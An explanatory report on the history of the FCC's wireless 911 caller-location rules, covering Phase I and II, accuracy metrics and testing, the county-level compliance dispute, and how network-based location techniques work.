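# The FCC's wireless 911 location-accuracy rules and how they put location hardware in phones

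## Wireless 911 calls and the 1996 decision to require caller location

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio services in the United States, requires mobile phone companies, or carriers, to tell the emergency services where 911 calls are coming from. It adopted the first of these rules in June 1996 and later extended them to cover phones that help work out their own position, calls from inside buildings, and the caller's vertical position. The FCC has mostly set the results carriers must achieve and let them choose the technology. Phones nevertheless came to include location hardware as standard. How far the rules caused this also matters outside telephony, because a proposed US rule would require exported AI chips to allow their location to be verified.

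### How a landline call carried an address

The first 911 call was made in Haleyville, Alabama, in 1968. In the early systems, the local telephone exchange recognised the three digits and connected the caller to a single public safety answering point (PSAP), the local call centre that answers 911 calls and sends help. The operator couldn't see the caller's number or address and had to ask for them. *A Report on Technical and Operational Issues*, which the telecommunications consultant Dale Hatfield wrote for the FCC in 2002, traces how the telephone companies improved on this.

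Phone companies began by sending the caller's number along with the call, over a signalling system they had built to bill long-distance calls. A landline number belongs to a wire that ends at a known building, so the companies could use their records to match the number to a name and address. They put those records into a database. When a call arrived, equipment at the call centre sent the number to the database over a separate data line and received the address.

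It was still unclear which call centre should get the call, because exchange areas rarely match town or county boundaries. One exchange might serve several towns, and one city might have many exchanges. A switch called a selective router chose the call centre by looking up the caller's number in a second database, which drew on a street guide that assigned each address to a call centre. Hatfield distinguishes enhanced 911 (E911) from the basic service by this routing step. 911 reached 89 percent of landline phones by 1996, and about 85 percent of 911 services had some enhanced features, according to the FCC's *Report and Order and Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1996), which contained the first wireless rules.

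Every step relied on a phone number to identify a place, which a mobile number cannot do because its owner may be anywhere and may move during the call. Several cell sites may also pick up the same signal, so it was uncertain which call centre should receive the call. Carriers therefore offered only basic 911, while the number of people relying on it rose fast. The FCC counted almost 18 million wireless calls to 911 and similar emergency numbers in 1994, and 33.8 million cellular subscribers at the end of 1995, 40 percent more than a year earlier. In a survey the FCC cited, 62 percent of cellular users named safety and security as their main reason for buying a phone. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1997) gives industry figures of about 50 million subscribers by the summer of 1997 and more than 21 million emergency calls in 1996, or some 59,000 a day.

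### Who had to act

Several kinds of organisation had to act before a mobile caller's position could reach a dispatcher. The carriers ran the radio networks and would have to locate the caller. The call centres, which answer to state and local authorities, needed new equipment to receive and use a latitude and longitude. Local telephone companies linked the carriers to the call centres and typically ran the selective routers and the address databases. Hatfield found that early planning had not fully included these companies and that nobody had defined their duties well.

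The FCC's *Fourth Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2000) names the suppliers. Nokia, Motorola and Ericsson made handsets, and Qualcomm and SiRF made chips that receive GPS signals. Other companies, the location vendors, sold technology for finding phones. TruePosition and U.S. Wireless used equipment in the carrier's network, while SnapTrack, which Qualcomm bought in March 2000, used GPS in the phone. The vendors' optimism about what was ready and the carriers' pessimism both deserve some skepticism, because the vendors stood to gain from a mandate and the carriers feared that they would not recover their costs.

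Two associations represented public safety: APCO, the Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials International, and NENA, short for National Emergency Number Association. They often acted together with NASNA, which represents the state officials who administer 911. The Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA), whose members included carriers and manufacturers, represented the wireless industry.

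### The 1996 order and the agreement behind it

The FCC opened the matter in October 1994 with a notice that proposed three steps over five years. Carriers would report the cell site after one year, the caller's approximate position and distance from the cell site after three, and the caller's position in three dimensions after five. Public safety groups wanted binding dates. Carriers generally opposed them, arguing that location systems were unproven. CTIA told the FCC that of the solutions being developed at the time, "none has been commercially demonstrated" to meet the agency's goals. Location-system suppliers replied that the technology already existed or would arrive in time.

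The two sides moved closer on 12 February 1996, after the formal comment period had closed, when CTIA filed a joint proposal with APCO, NENA and NASNA, known as the Consensus Agreement. CTIA accepted that five years was enough, and the public safety groups agreed to drop the intermediate step and the reporting of height. Both sides asked for state and local funding to cover the costs of carriers and call centres. They still disagreed about the first stage, for which CTIA wanted 18 months and the public safety groups wanted 12.

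The FCC adopted most of this in its order of 12 June 1996. The agency accepted that demand should generally decide which services carriers offer, but held that its mandate to promote safety called for more direct action here. It agreed that the intermediate step could become a costly detour. It thought height would be harder to measure within five years and would help little outside the downtown areas of major cities. The economic case was weaker. Estimates of the total cost ran from $510 million to $7.5 billion, depending on the technology, and the FCC relied on its expectation that mass production and competition would lower costs.

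Phase I, due on 1 April 1998, requires a carrier to send the call centre the caller's number and the location of the cell site that received the call. As Hatfield explains, this needed little or no change to the landline system. The carrier reserves a set of dummy telephone numbers for each cell site. When someone dials 911, the carrier's switch picks a free dummy number and sends it with the call, and the selective router looks up that number as it would any landline number. Meanwhile, the switch sends the caller's real number and the cell site to the address database, where the call centre's equipment retrieves them. The operator can then call back if the connection drops, but the only location information available is the cell site. Such systems were already running in New Jersey when the FCC wrote the rule.

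Phase II, which fell due on 1 October 2001, requires the latitude and longitude of the phone itself, to a stated accuracy that began at 125 metres for about two-thirds of calls. When the FCC set this requirement in 1996, there was no working service to copy. The FCC pointed to trials of location technology and treated the Consensus Agreement as confirmation that the deadline was feasible. The agreement was limited evidence of that, because the associations' leaders could accept a deadline before anyone had shown that a system worked across a national network. It also did not represent the whole industry, since the carriers BellSouth and GTE and a second trade association, PCIA, disputed the deadlines. The five years were in effect time to finish the technology. In 2000, the FCC called the date ambitious because it had depended on research, testing and development by many parties at once.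 With less than 14 months to go, the agency would say only that a number of suitable technologies were available or soon would be.

In 1996 the FCC also expected carriers to locate callers through their networks, without changes to phones. Its 1994 notice had raised the possibility of technical requirements for handsets, cut-off dates for making and importing phones that did not meet them, and warning labels. The carriers and manufacturers who commented unanimously opposed these ideas. After the Consensus Agreement the FCC dropped them as unnecessary, leaving handset makers with no location duty of their own. The rules would later set quotas for location-capable phones.

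### Whom the rules bind, and when service falls due

The location duties fall on carriers. The 1996 order covered cellular companies, newer digital operators known as broadband PCS, and specialised mobile radio operators that offered two-way voice calls over the public telephone network and competed with the other two groups. It excluded paging, data-only services, local dispatch radio and satellite phones. The FCC judged that the cost of covering local dispatch operators would outweigh the benefit, and feared that some would disconnect from the public network to avoid the rule. Rural carriers also asked for an exemption, but the FCC only allowed them to apply for individual waivers.

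In 1997 the FCC refined the definition, limiting the duties to carriers whose networks can hand a call from one cell to the next without a break. That test remains in the current rule, published as *911 Service* in the eCFR, the federal government's online collection of regulations. Resellers, which sell service on another company's network, have had their own duty since the end of 2006.

The FCC relied on the Communications Act of 1934 for its authority. Section 1 gives the agency the purpose of "promoting safety of life and property" through wire and radio communication. Section 301 requires a federal licence for radio transmission, and section 303(r) lets the FCC set the rules and conditions needed to carry out the Act. Since carriers cannot operate without licences, the FCC could attach a location duty to their use of the airwaves. In October 1999 Congress passed the Wireless Communications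 and Public Safety Act, or 911 Act, which in the FCC's reading "ratified and extended" what the agency had done. The law's stated purposes include further deployment of wireless 911 and help for the states, but no accuracy figure, so the FCC still set the numbers and deadlines itself.

Whatever the date in the rules, a carrier must deliver Phase I or Phase II service in an area only after the local call centre has requested it and can receive and use the data. The carrier then normally has six months to act. The 1996 order also required a mechanism for recovering the costs of the service to be in place, while the present rule requires only that the call centre can recover its own costs.

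Disputes arose over whether call centres were ready, and in October 2001, in response to a petition from the city of Richardson, Texas, the FCC clarified what makes a request valid. Under the current rule in the eCFR, a call centre must show that it has ordered its equipment, that suppliers have committed to have it working within the six months, and that it has asked the local telephone company for the necessary lines and upgrades. A carrier may demand proof within 15 days of the request, and the six-month period pauses if the call centre does not respond within another 15 days. If the carrier still believes at the end of the six months that the call centre is not ready, it may suspend work by filing an affidavit from a director or officer. Once the call centre notifies the carrier that it is ready, the carrier has 90 days to comply.

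The request condition spared carriers from building a location service where no call centre could receive the data. It also made the spread of wireless location depend on local funding and attention, which were uneven in 2002. Hatfield reported that a number of states lacked a statewide coordinating body or a suitable way to recover costs, and he listed "fatigue" among the call centres as a separate obstacle. More than 200 counties then lacked even basic 911. The later quotas for selling location-capable phones applied whether or not any call centre had asked for the data.

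### Results, methods and radio standards

Phase II is a performance-based rule, which regulators distinguish from a design rule because it sets a result without prescribing the method. A carrier must deliver a latitude and longitude of a certain accuracy, and may use receivers at its cell sites, a chip in the phone, or both.

The same regulation requires manufacturers to program every phone made since 3 May 2004 that can dial only 911 with the digits 911 followed by seven digits from its serial number. They must also attach a durable label explaining, among other things, that the operator cannot call back. An inspector can check this design rule by examining one phone, whereas checking Phase II compliance requires comparing reported positions with true ones over many calls.

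The FCC said in 1996 that it preferred "general performance criteria" because detailed standards, such as those for interfaces between networks, called for expertise and consultation that carriers, public safety bodies and standards committees could better provide. It required the main associations to report on their progress each year and reserved the right to step in. In 1997 the FCC restated the principle, describing its rules as "technology-neutral".

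Carriers at the time used four different digital radio standards (CDMA, GSM, TDMA and iDEN), which complicated neutrality between location methods. Each standard needed its own handsets and network equipment, so a location method that worked for one carrier was not necessarily sold for another's network.

### Main rules, 1996 to 2025

The dates up to 2000 follow the FCC's orders, and the later ones follow the eCFR.

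| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| June 1996 | FCC adopts Phase I and Phase II |
| 1 April 1998 | Phase I due: caller's number and cell site |
| Autumn 1999 | FCC sets separate accuracy and timing rules for handset-based solutions; Congress passes the 911 Act |
| September 2000 | FCC revises the schedule for location-capable handsets |
| 1 October 2001 | Phase II begins; carriers with handset-based solutions must start selling location-capable handsets |
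| 31 December 2001 | 25 percent of newly activated handsets must be location-capable |
| 30 June 2002 | 50 percent of newly activated handsets |
| 31 December 2002 | 100 percent of newly activated digital handsets |
| 31 December 2005 | 95 percent of all handsets in use by a carrier's subscribers |
| 18 January 2011 | Start of timetable for meeting the accuracy standard in each county or call-centre area, with steps to 2019 |
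| April 2015 | Indoor rules take effect: a validated address or a position within 50 metres for 40 percent of all wireless 911 calls within two years, rising to 80 percent within six |
| 3 April 2021 | Nationwide carriers must deploy vertical location, or a validated address with floor or flat, in the 25 largest markets |
| 6 January 2022 | All carriers must send a validated address with floor or flat where technically feasible |
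| 3 April 2023 | Vertical location or validated address in the 50 largest markets |
| 3 April 2025 | Vertical location or validated address nationwide |

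## How the accuracy standard is defined and measured

Location errors vary from call to call, so an accuracy rule has to combine many errors into a single pass or fail. The FCC replaced its original formula in 1999, and in 2010 it shrank the area over which carriers may pool their results. Whether a carrier passes also depends on how it chooses its test calls, which the FCC left mostly to guidelines.

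### Root mean square and percentiles

The error on a call is the horizontal distance between the phone's true position and the position the carrier reports. The 1996 rule limited the root mean square of these errors to 125 metres. To calculate it, a tester squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root of the average:

RMS = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

Here e₁ to eₙ are the errors in metres on n calls. Squaring gives large errors much more weight, so one error of 1,000 metres counts as much as 400 errors of 50 metres. In a set of 100 calls, a single error of 1,250 metres brings the root mean square to the 125-metre limit even if the other 99 positions are perfect.

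In its 1997 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the FCC restated the duty as locating callers within 125 metres in 67 percent of cases, and treated this as roughly equivalent to the root mean square calculation. It relied on tests by two location companies, Associated Group and KSI, whose systems came within 125 metres two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. The two versions agree only when the errors follow a regular pattern. If the north–south and east–west errors follow independent normal curves of equal width, about 63 percent of positions fall within the root mean square distance. A few very large errors make the two versions diverge, because they raise the root mean square sharply but barely change the share of calls within 125 metres.

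Suppose a system is off by 50 metres on 95 calls and by 1,000 metres on the other five. The squared errors add up to 5,237,500, and the five bad calls contribute more than 95 percent of that. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives about 229 metres, so the system fails the 1996 rule's 125-metre limit, although its error was only 50 metres on 95 of the 100 calls.

In September 1999, the FCC replaced its root mean square standard with what it called a "more workable and understandable standard". The FCC's *Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems* (1999) sets two accuracy limits for each type of solution. Network-based solutions locate the phone using equipment in the carrier's network, while handset-based solutions use special hardware or software in the phone. The handset limits are tighter, partly to compensate for the time subscribers would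 take to replace their phones.

| Solution | 67 percent of calls within | 95 percent of calls within |
|---|---|---|
| Network-based | 100 metres | 300 metres |
| Handset-based | 50 metres | 150 metres |

To apply a percentile standard to 100 calls, a tester sorts the errors from smallest to largest and looks at the 67th and the 95th. In the example, both are 50 metres, so the system that failed the old rule passes the new handset rule. The five calls it misplaced by a kilometre don't affect the result, and wouldn't even if their errors were much larger.

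Other systems, such as one that misses by 120 metres on every call, pass the 1996 rule but fail both the network and handset versions of the 1999 rule. The FCC had therefore asked for better positions on most calls and removed the penalty for very bad ones. It did this because radio conditions sometimes make it impossible to locate a phone, and the FCC expected carriers to send the cell site's location in those cases. But the percentile standard treats a wrong position the same as a missing one, even though a wrong one is more dangerous because a dispatcher may act on it.

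### The testing guidelines of April 2000

Some carriers worried that unless the FCC specified how to test location systems, it might reject ones they had already bought. The agency responded in 2000 with *Guidelines for Testing and Verifying the Accuracy of Wireless E911 Location Systems*, known as OET Bulletin 71 after the FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology. Carriers could use other methods based on sound engineering and statistics, but following the voluntary guidelines gave them a "strong presumption" that they had used appropriate means to comply.

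Several parties had asked the FCC to test each phone model once and approve it for use everywhere, as it does for other radio equipment. The agency considered this premature because the same phone performs differently in a forest, in a suburb and between high-rise buildings, and nobody had yet identified the measurements that would predict its accuracy in all of them. Carriers therefore had to show compliance in the places they served.

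In the main method, a tester generates random coordinates across the service area and sends a crew to each point to make a call. The crew measures its true position with differential GPS, which uses a ground station to correct satellite positions and is typically accurate to 3 to 5 metres. The crew then records the distance between the true position and the reported one. Several details of the procedure can raise or lower a carrier's score.

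The FCC preferred test points that matched where people make 911 calls. Where those data did not exist, it accepted the locations of ordinary wireless calls or the distribution of the population. The score therefore reflects accuracy for the average caller, and remote spots count for little. If test points were spread evenly, those in a rural county would mostly be in fields and woods. Weighting by calls or population probably helps systems that measure signals at cell sites, since carriers build more sites where more people call. It could help or hurt satellite receivers, because it takes test points out of forests and adds some between tall buildings. The FCC acknowledged that there was little factual information on which to base the weights, and suggested asking local public safety officials.

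Measured accuracy also depends on time, because a system can often improve its first estimate. The guidelines let a carrier try repeatedly for up to 30 seconds after the caller sends the call and count the latest result. This is reasonable for the ambulance crew, who need the best position and can receive it on the way. The switch that chooses a call centre cannot wait as long, so the FCC asked testers to record separately how soon the first position arrived. The FCC also tried to stop carriers from preparing the phone before the test by requiring it to spend at least 15 minutes in its normal off condition, unless it had a low-power mode that kept its location receiver ready.

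The 30-second limit is now binding. Under the rule in the eCFR, the time runs from when the user initiates the call until the position reaches the carrier's location information centre, so it does not include passing the position on to the dispatcher. Carriers may also leave out calls that last less than 30 seconds. This is reasonable because the technology has not had its full time to work, but it excludes callers who hang up or lose the connection early and may not have managed to say where they are.

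The accuracy score also leaves out places without service. In Bulletin 71, the FCC asked carriers to report failed calls but to calculate accuracy only from completed ones. If a crew visits 100 points, gets no signal at ten of them, and obtains a position within 150 metres at 86 of the other 90, the carrier records 95.6 percent, even though only 86 of the 100 points produced a position that accurate. The exclusion keeps the location rule from becoming a coverage rule, but it also means that coverage gaps don't lower a carrier's score. The FCC also let carriers begin without testing calls from moving vehicles, because it did not want the problems of testing them to delay the first results.

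The FCC wanted enough test calls to establish compliance with 90 percent confidence, which made the test considerably harder but kept a carrier from passing through a lucky sample. If a system places exactly 95 percent of calls within the outer limit, the probability that all n test calls fall within it is 0.95ⁿ. The FCC's table of sample sizes starts at 45 calls because that is where this probability first falls below 10 percent. With 45 calls, all must be within the outer limit. With 75 calls and a handset-based solution, 57 must be within 50 metres and all 75 within 150 metres. With 100 calls, the carrier may miss the outer limit once if it places 75 within the inner one.

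The system with 95 errors of 50 metres and five of 1,000 metres would therefore fail if those were the results of a 100-call test. Those errors would meet the standard if they covered all of the carrier's calls, but as a sample they leave too much doubt about the calls that weren't tested. Larger samples need a smaller margin, so a carrier close to the limit has to pay for more test calls. As a result, the cost of testing depended on how many separate areas carriers had to test.

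Carriers could also use a predictive model to estimate the share of calls within each limit for each type of terrain. If the estimates for some terrain fell short, the FCC told them to take an average weighted by the likely number of 911 calls from each part of the service area. The method was statistically sound, but it let good results in one place offset bad results in another.

### Averaging over large areas

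The 1996 order required carriers to calculate accuracy from all 911 calls in "a service area" and set no limit on the area's size. In Bulletin 71, the FCC suggested the area covered by a call centre, but also allowed larger ones and let carriers verify areas "separately or in combination". The FCC did not let them count the same area in two tests because accuracy was easy to achieve there. Carriers later reported results for entire states or regions, according to *FCC sets E911 deadlines* in the trade magazine Urgent Communications.

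A carrier with a handset-based solution might serve a populous county A and a rural county B, with these results against the 150-metre limit:

| | Calls | Within 150 metres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 900 | 882 | 98 percent |
| County B | 100 | 68 | 68 percent |
| Both counties | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0 percent |

Together, the counties meet the 95 percent requirement exactly, although nearly a third of the callers in county B are more than 150 metres from the location the dispatcher sees. If county A reached 100 percent, county B could fall to 50 percent and the carrier would still pass. Averaging also gives the carrier more reason to invest in county A, where a gain of one percentage point adds nine accurately located calls to the total, than in county B, where it adds one.

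The call centre in county B receives a latitude and longitude with each call but cannot tell which ones to trust. The FCC wrote in the Federal Register (2008) that call centres often answered with "What is the address of your emergency?" because they could not rely on the carriers' data. It cited a Consumer Reports estimate that call centres in nearly half of the country did not receive accurate locations.

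### From APCO's request to the court stay, 2004 to 2008

On 6 October 2004, the public safety association APCO asked the FCC to rule that carriers must meet the standard in each call centre's area. According to APCO's *Wireless 9-1-1 Deployment and Management Effective Practices Guide*, a 2005 grant then paid for APCO's own performance tests in seven call-centre areas across the country. APCO published its assessment in 2007.

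The FCC took up the request in June 2007 and adopted an order on 11 September. Its chairman, Kevin Martin, argued that meeting the standard across New York State by locating callers in Manhattan "does not help first responders in Buffalo". The order gave carriers until 11 September 2012 to comply in every call-centre area that could receive Phase II data, with two intermediate steps:

- By September 2008, they had to meet the standard in each Economic Area, a region much larger than a county.
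- By September 2010, they had to meet it in each metropolitan and rural service area and in 75 percent of call-centre areas. In the rest, they could miss the distance limits by up to half, so that 75 metres would do in place of 50.

The FCC wrote that it was "unreasonable to think" it had ever envisioned averaging over a carrier's entire national network. That position fit the rule's purpose, but the agency had never written a limit on the averaging area into the rule, and its own guidelines had allowed carriers to combine areas.

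Some commenters proposed measuring accuracy by state. The FCC replied that a state is large enough to leave some call centres with useless data, and that residents of big states would fare worst. It added that carriers able to comply across a small state could probably comply in each call-centre area if they spent enough. This last argument is weaker, because even in a small state, statewide measurement can average results from a city with those from the countryside. Carriers also said that existing technology could not meet the standard locally. The FCC answered that in many cases the technology could, and accused carriers of failing to distinguish what is impossible from what costs more money.

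Cost was still a serious objection. Urgent Communications expected nationwide carriers to need thousands of compliance reports a year instead of a few hundred. Bulletin 71 set a minimum of 45 calls per area, so testing 3,000 areas would take 135,000 calls, each from a point whose true position testers had to establish. Tim Lorello of TeleCommunication Systems, which sold 911 location services to carriers, warned in Urgent Communications' *STILL WAITING* that the cost could be significant. Commissioner Jonathan Adelstein shared the concern and dissented from part of the order. He regretted that the FCC had settled the details without using the expertise of industry and public safety groups, including APCO's test report.

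The Rural Cellular Association and T-Mobile challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Sprint Nextel, Verizon Wireless and AT&T joined them in asking for the order to be suspended until the court ruled, and the court granted a stay on 25 March 2008. The stay was still in force when the first deadline passed that September, so no carrier ever had to meet any part of the 2007 timetable.

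### The compromise

On 14 July 2008 the public safety groups APCO and NENA told the FCC that they would accept measurement by county. Counties have stable boundaries, and many call centres already served exactly one county. On 31 July the FCC, citing the groups' support for revised rules, asked the court to vacate the order (cancel its legal effect) and send it back. On 17 September the court agreed to send it back.

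APCO and NENA had meanwhile negotiated two sets of accuracy figures, one with Verizon Wireless for handset-based solutions and one with AT&T for network-based solutions. Sprint Nextel supported the handset-based figures. The FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2008) sought comment on both proposals. In November 2008 the agency made them binding on Verizon Wireless and Sprint Nextel as conditions for approving Verizon's purchase of Alltel and Sprint's transaction with Clearwire. T-Mobile accepted the network-based figures in June 2010 after winning some changes, which the Rural Cellular Association supported.

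On 23 September 2010, almost six years after APCO's request, the FCC adopted *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements*, which requires a carrier to meet the standard separately in each county or each call-centre area, whichever the carrier prefers. The deadlines run from 18 January 2011.

| Deadline | Handset-based solutions | Network-based solutions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | | 67 percent within 100 metres in 60 percent of counties |
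| January 2013 | 67 percent within 50 metres and 80 percent within 150 metres | |
| January 2014 | | 67 percent within 100 metres in 70 percent of counties; 90 percent within 300 metres in 60 percent |
| January 2016 | | 67 percent within 100 metres in all counties; 90 percent within 300 metres in 70 percent |
| January 2019 | 67 percent within 50 metres and 90 percent within 150 metres | 90 percent within 300 metres in 85 percent of counties |

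At the stage that covers 60 percent of counties, those counties must contain at least 70 percent of the population the carrier serves. At the stage that covers 70 percent, they must contain at least 80 percent of that population. This prevents a carrier from starting with small, easy counties and leaving its cities for later.

County B in the example now fails, because its 68 percent is below even the temporary requirement of 80 percent. In exchange, the public safety groups accepted an outer limit that covers 90 percent of calls instead of 95, which doubles the share of calls in each county that can fall outside it. A carrier that places 91 percent of calls within 150 metres in every county would have failed the 1999 standard but passes the final 2010 one. The FCC acknowledged that it was relaxing the handset requirement.

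By requiring carriers to meet the standard in each county instead of on average over a large area, the FCC also made network-based location much harder to use alone, although the rule remained formally neutral between technologies. APCO, NENA and AT&T wrote in their letter that network-based carriers could not meet the county standard everywhere with their existing systems and might have to add location-capable phones. The rule let these carriers blend results from those phones into their scores.

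The 2010 standard applies only to outdoor measurements. This was a significant concession, because Bulletin 71 had provided for random test points inside buildings and had instructed crews to choose floors that reflected where people call from. Intrado, a supplier of 911 systems, objected to treating indoor calls separately, noting that they were increasing. The FCC postponed the matter, encouraged an industry group to study it, and did not adopt separate indoor tests until 2015.

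### Exclusions, objections and replies

Carriers may exempt up to 15 percent of their counties from the 150-metre limit because of heavy forest, but the 50-metre limit still applies there. Verizon Wireless explained that trees block the path between satellites and the phone, which makes an accurate position less likely. Several carriers wanted a broader exemption. The Rural Cellular Association asked for 25 percent at first and 20 percent later, and for all kinds of terrain to count. United States Cellular complained that nobody had explained the 15 percent figure or why only forest qualified. Verizon Wireless, which had agreed to the forest wording in 2008, asked two years later for permission to exclude counties for any reason.

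APCO and NENA replied that a broader exclusion could exempt large metropolitan counties, because tall buildings also block satellite signals. They expected forested counties, by contrast, to have few residents. The FCC agreed. It also required carriers to file a public list of the counties they exempted and to report changes within 30 days, so that a call centre could check whether its county was on the list.

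The FCC gave network-based carriers a different exclusion, for places where a phone cannot reach the three cell sites needed to triangulate its position. T-Mobile had proposed exempting any county with fewer than three sites. The FCC thought this was too crude, because a phone may also reach sites across the county line, and the three sites in an Alaskan borough may serve three towns far apart. It instead exempted the areas where triangulation was impossible, partly because it feared carriers would otherwise shut down service there. The exclusion expired on 18 January 2019.

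Smaller carriers objected to the county standard as a whole. The Rural Telecommunications Group, a trade association, said its members would have to build many cell sites solely to locate callers, and had too few customers to pay for them. GCI, an Alaskan carrier, argued that the rule would discourage investment in the places that most needed coverage. Corr Wireless wanted the FCC to require only the cell site's location where fewer than four cells overlapped. APCO and NENA answered that such an exception would leave many parts of the country with only Phase I service, and that carriers with real difficulties could apply for waivers.

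The FCC sided with the public safety groups, noting that none of the carriers had given a figure for the cost. This was a fair criticism of companies that wanted an exemption, but it placed the burden of proof on firms such as NTELOS, which had said it lacked the staff to run the tests. The chairman, Julius Genachowski, cited emergency staff in Fairfax, Virginia, who had told him that poor location data could delay responders by six minutes or more.

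T-Mobile and the two rural associations also proposed replacing the percentages with a requirement that every 3G phone made in or imported into the United States after a certain date contain assisted GPS, and that carriers use it. They argued that the FCC could easily monitor and enforce this. Carriers had opposed handset requirements in 1996, but by 2009 these carriers preferred such a requirement to proving their accuracy county by county. APCO and NENA opposed the idea and asked for a timetable with progress reports, and the FCC kept the performance-based rule.

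### Telling the call centre how good a position is

APCO's 2004 request also said that dispatchers need to know how far to trust each caller's reported position, whatever area the FCC chose for its tests. Since January 2013, carriers have had to send an uncertainty and a confidence figure with each call if the call centre asks for them. The uncertainty is the radius of a circle around the reported position, and the confidence is the probability that the caller is inside it. AT&T reported that carriers had agreed on a confidence of about 68 percent, which leaves roughly one caller in three outside the circle. If responders arrive and find nobody, they can search nearby if the circle is small, or the dispatcher can send more people if it is large.

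The uncertainty figures also offered carriers a cheaper way to monitor compliance. Under the 2010 rule, a carrier that had tested a county once could follow the trend in these figures instead of making more test calls. But the location system calculates the figures itself, so they can miss its errors. If the carrier has recorded the wrong coordinates for an antenna, for example, positions may shift while the uncertainty circles stay the same size, and only a comparison with a known point will reveal the mistake. In 2011, the FCC required periodic outdoor tests and told carriers to share the results with call centres (Federal Register, 2011).

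## Locating a caller from the network

A network-based solution finds a phone from the signal it sends to the cell sites during a call. The phone needs no new parts or software, so a carrier can locate old phones as easily as new ones. The FCC had this approach in mind in 1996, and suppliers were developing several versions of it.

### Arrival times, angles and stored patterns

Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If the carrier knew exactly when a phone sent a signal, the arrival time at one cell site would give the distance between them. Ordinary phones don't keep time precisely enough for this, so a time-difference-of-arrival (TDOA) system compares the arrival times at two sites. The unknown sending time is the same for both and drops out of the subtraction:

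d₁ − d₂ = c × (t₁ − t₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the phone to the two sites, t₁ and t₂ are the arrival times, and c is the speed of light. The places that fit the result form a hyperbola, a curve on which every point is the same amount closer to one site than to the other. A third site gives a second hyperbola, and the phone is where the two cross.

If site B is 5 kilometres east of site A, and site C is 3 kilometres east and 4 kilometres north of A, a caller's signal might reach C first, A 3.33 microseconds later, and B another 3.33 microseconds after that. The signal travels about 1 kilometre in 3.33 microseconds, so the caller must be 1 kilometre closer to C than to A, and 1 kilometre closer to A than to B. The only point that meets both conditions is 1.8 kilometres east and 2.4 kilometres north of A. It is 2 kilometres from C, 3 kilometres from A and 4 kilometres from B.

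The clocks at the sites have to agree closely. An error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the measured distance difference by 30 metres, which shifts the hyperbola by 15 metres on the line between the two sites and by more elsewhere. Buildings and hills often cause larger errors. A signal that bounces off a building arrives late, so the phone appears farther from that site than it is.

An angle-of-arrival system measures the direction of the signal instead. The carrier installs a row of antennas at the cell site. A signal from one side reaches the nearest antenna slightly before the next, and the system calculates the angle from the delay. Lines drawn from two sites cross at the caller, unless the caller is close to the line that joins the sites. The position error grows with distance. If the angle is wrong by two degrees, the line misses the caller by about 105 metres at 3 kilometres and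 by about 350 metres at 10 kilometres. Reflections are again a problem, because a signal may arrive from the direction of the building it bounced off.

Pattern matching, or location fingerprinting, uses the reflections. A crew first drives through the area and records how a phone's signal, including its echoes, arrives at the cell site from each known point. When someone calls 911, a computer searches the records for the closest match to the caller's signal. One cell site may be enough, because two places seldom produce the same set of echoes. The drawback is that the carrier must finish the survey before service begins and repeat it when new buildings or antennas change the patterns.

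U.S. Wireless tested fingerprinting with analogue phones in Billings, Montana, from May to August 1999. The FCC reported in 2000 that when the system calculated each position only once, 67 percent of its results were within 85.7 metres. The FCC required network-based solutions to locate the same share of calls within 100 metres. When the system tracked the phone continuously and chose the most reliable of several estimates, the error fell to about 20 metres. Results were similar in light urban, industrial, residential and suburban or rural areas.

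The state of Montana took part in the trial and audited it, so the trial's figures are more credible than other suppliers' announcements of success. But Billings has no large district of high-rise buildings, and the trial covered only analogue phones at a time when carriers were moving to digital ones. Evidence on locating phones that used the digital CDMA standard came from separate trials by TruePosition with Bell Atlantic Mobile in Pennsylvania and by U.S. Wireless in Baltimore. A year earlier, it had been unclear whether any location method would work with CDMA.

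### Where fewer than three cell sites receive the signal

With only two sites, a TDOA system can only place the phone somewhere along a hyperbola, which may run for kilometres across the countryside. With one site, it has no time difference to measure. The network may still be able to estimate the phone's distance from that site, but this places the phone somewhere on a ring around the site, or on part of a ring if the antenna covers only one direction.

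Carriers space their cell sites so that a phone can reach one and switch to the next without dropping the call. In sparsely populated areas, they have no reason to pay for overlapping coverage from a third site unless they need it to locate callers. Even in a town, distant sites may not detect a phone that is close to one site, because the network reduces the phone's transmitting power to save its battery and limit interference.

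Locating a caller also depends on how the sites are arranged. Rural carriers often build along highways, and United States Cellular told the FCC that sites in a straight line would make a network-based solution more expensive. If three sites stand exactly in line, the hyperbolas cross at two points, at equal distances on either side of the road. Both points give the same arrival times, so the system cannot determine which one is the caller's location. According to the FCC's 2010 order, GCI, the Alaskan carrier, wanted to measure compliance only inside circles with a four-mile radius that contained at least five sites with usable signals. Very few places in rural Alaska would have met that condition.

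### One investment for every phone

A carrier that equipped its cell sites could locate every caller they covered, including customers with old phones and visitors from other networks. Under the schedule still in the eCFR, it must cover half of its service area or population within six months of a call centre's request, and all of it within 18 months. A carrier that relied on handsets could deliver accurate positions only for customers with location-capable phones. For the rest, it had to send the location of the cell site or use the best other available method.

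In return for this immediate coverage, the FCC allowed network-based solutions errors twice as large as those of handset-based ones. The carrier Aerial Communications objected that the difference served no public safety purpose and distorted competition. The public safety groups APCO and NENA answered that supporters of handset-based solutions had offered better accuracy in exchange for more time to replace phones. The FCC added that its original rule had accidentally excluded handset-based solutions by setting one date for every technology, because nobody could replace every phone at once.

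This trade-off was reasonable while most people had older phones, because locating every caller to within 100 metres could help more people than locating only the few with new phones to within 50 metres. The advantage would shrink as people replaced their phones, and in 2000 the FCC already hoped to move eventually to a single standard.

The cost of a network-based solution depends mainly on the number of cell sites. United States Cellular estimated that TruePosition's equipment would cost about $90 million for more than 2,500 sites, or roughly $36,000 per site. A site on a remote highway needs much the same equipment as one in a town but serves far fewer customers, so a rural carrier pays more per subscriber. The FCC did not dispute the estimate, but replied that other suppliers might be cheaper and that the carrier would spend the money in stages as call centres asked for the service.

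The supplier Cell-Loc proposed to locate 911 callers at no charge to carriers and recover its costs by selling commercial location services, and U.S. Wireless had a similar plan. The FCC cited both plans as evidence that carriers might need to invest very little. That evidence was weak because the plans depended on a market for location services that hardly existed yet.

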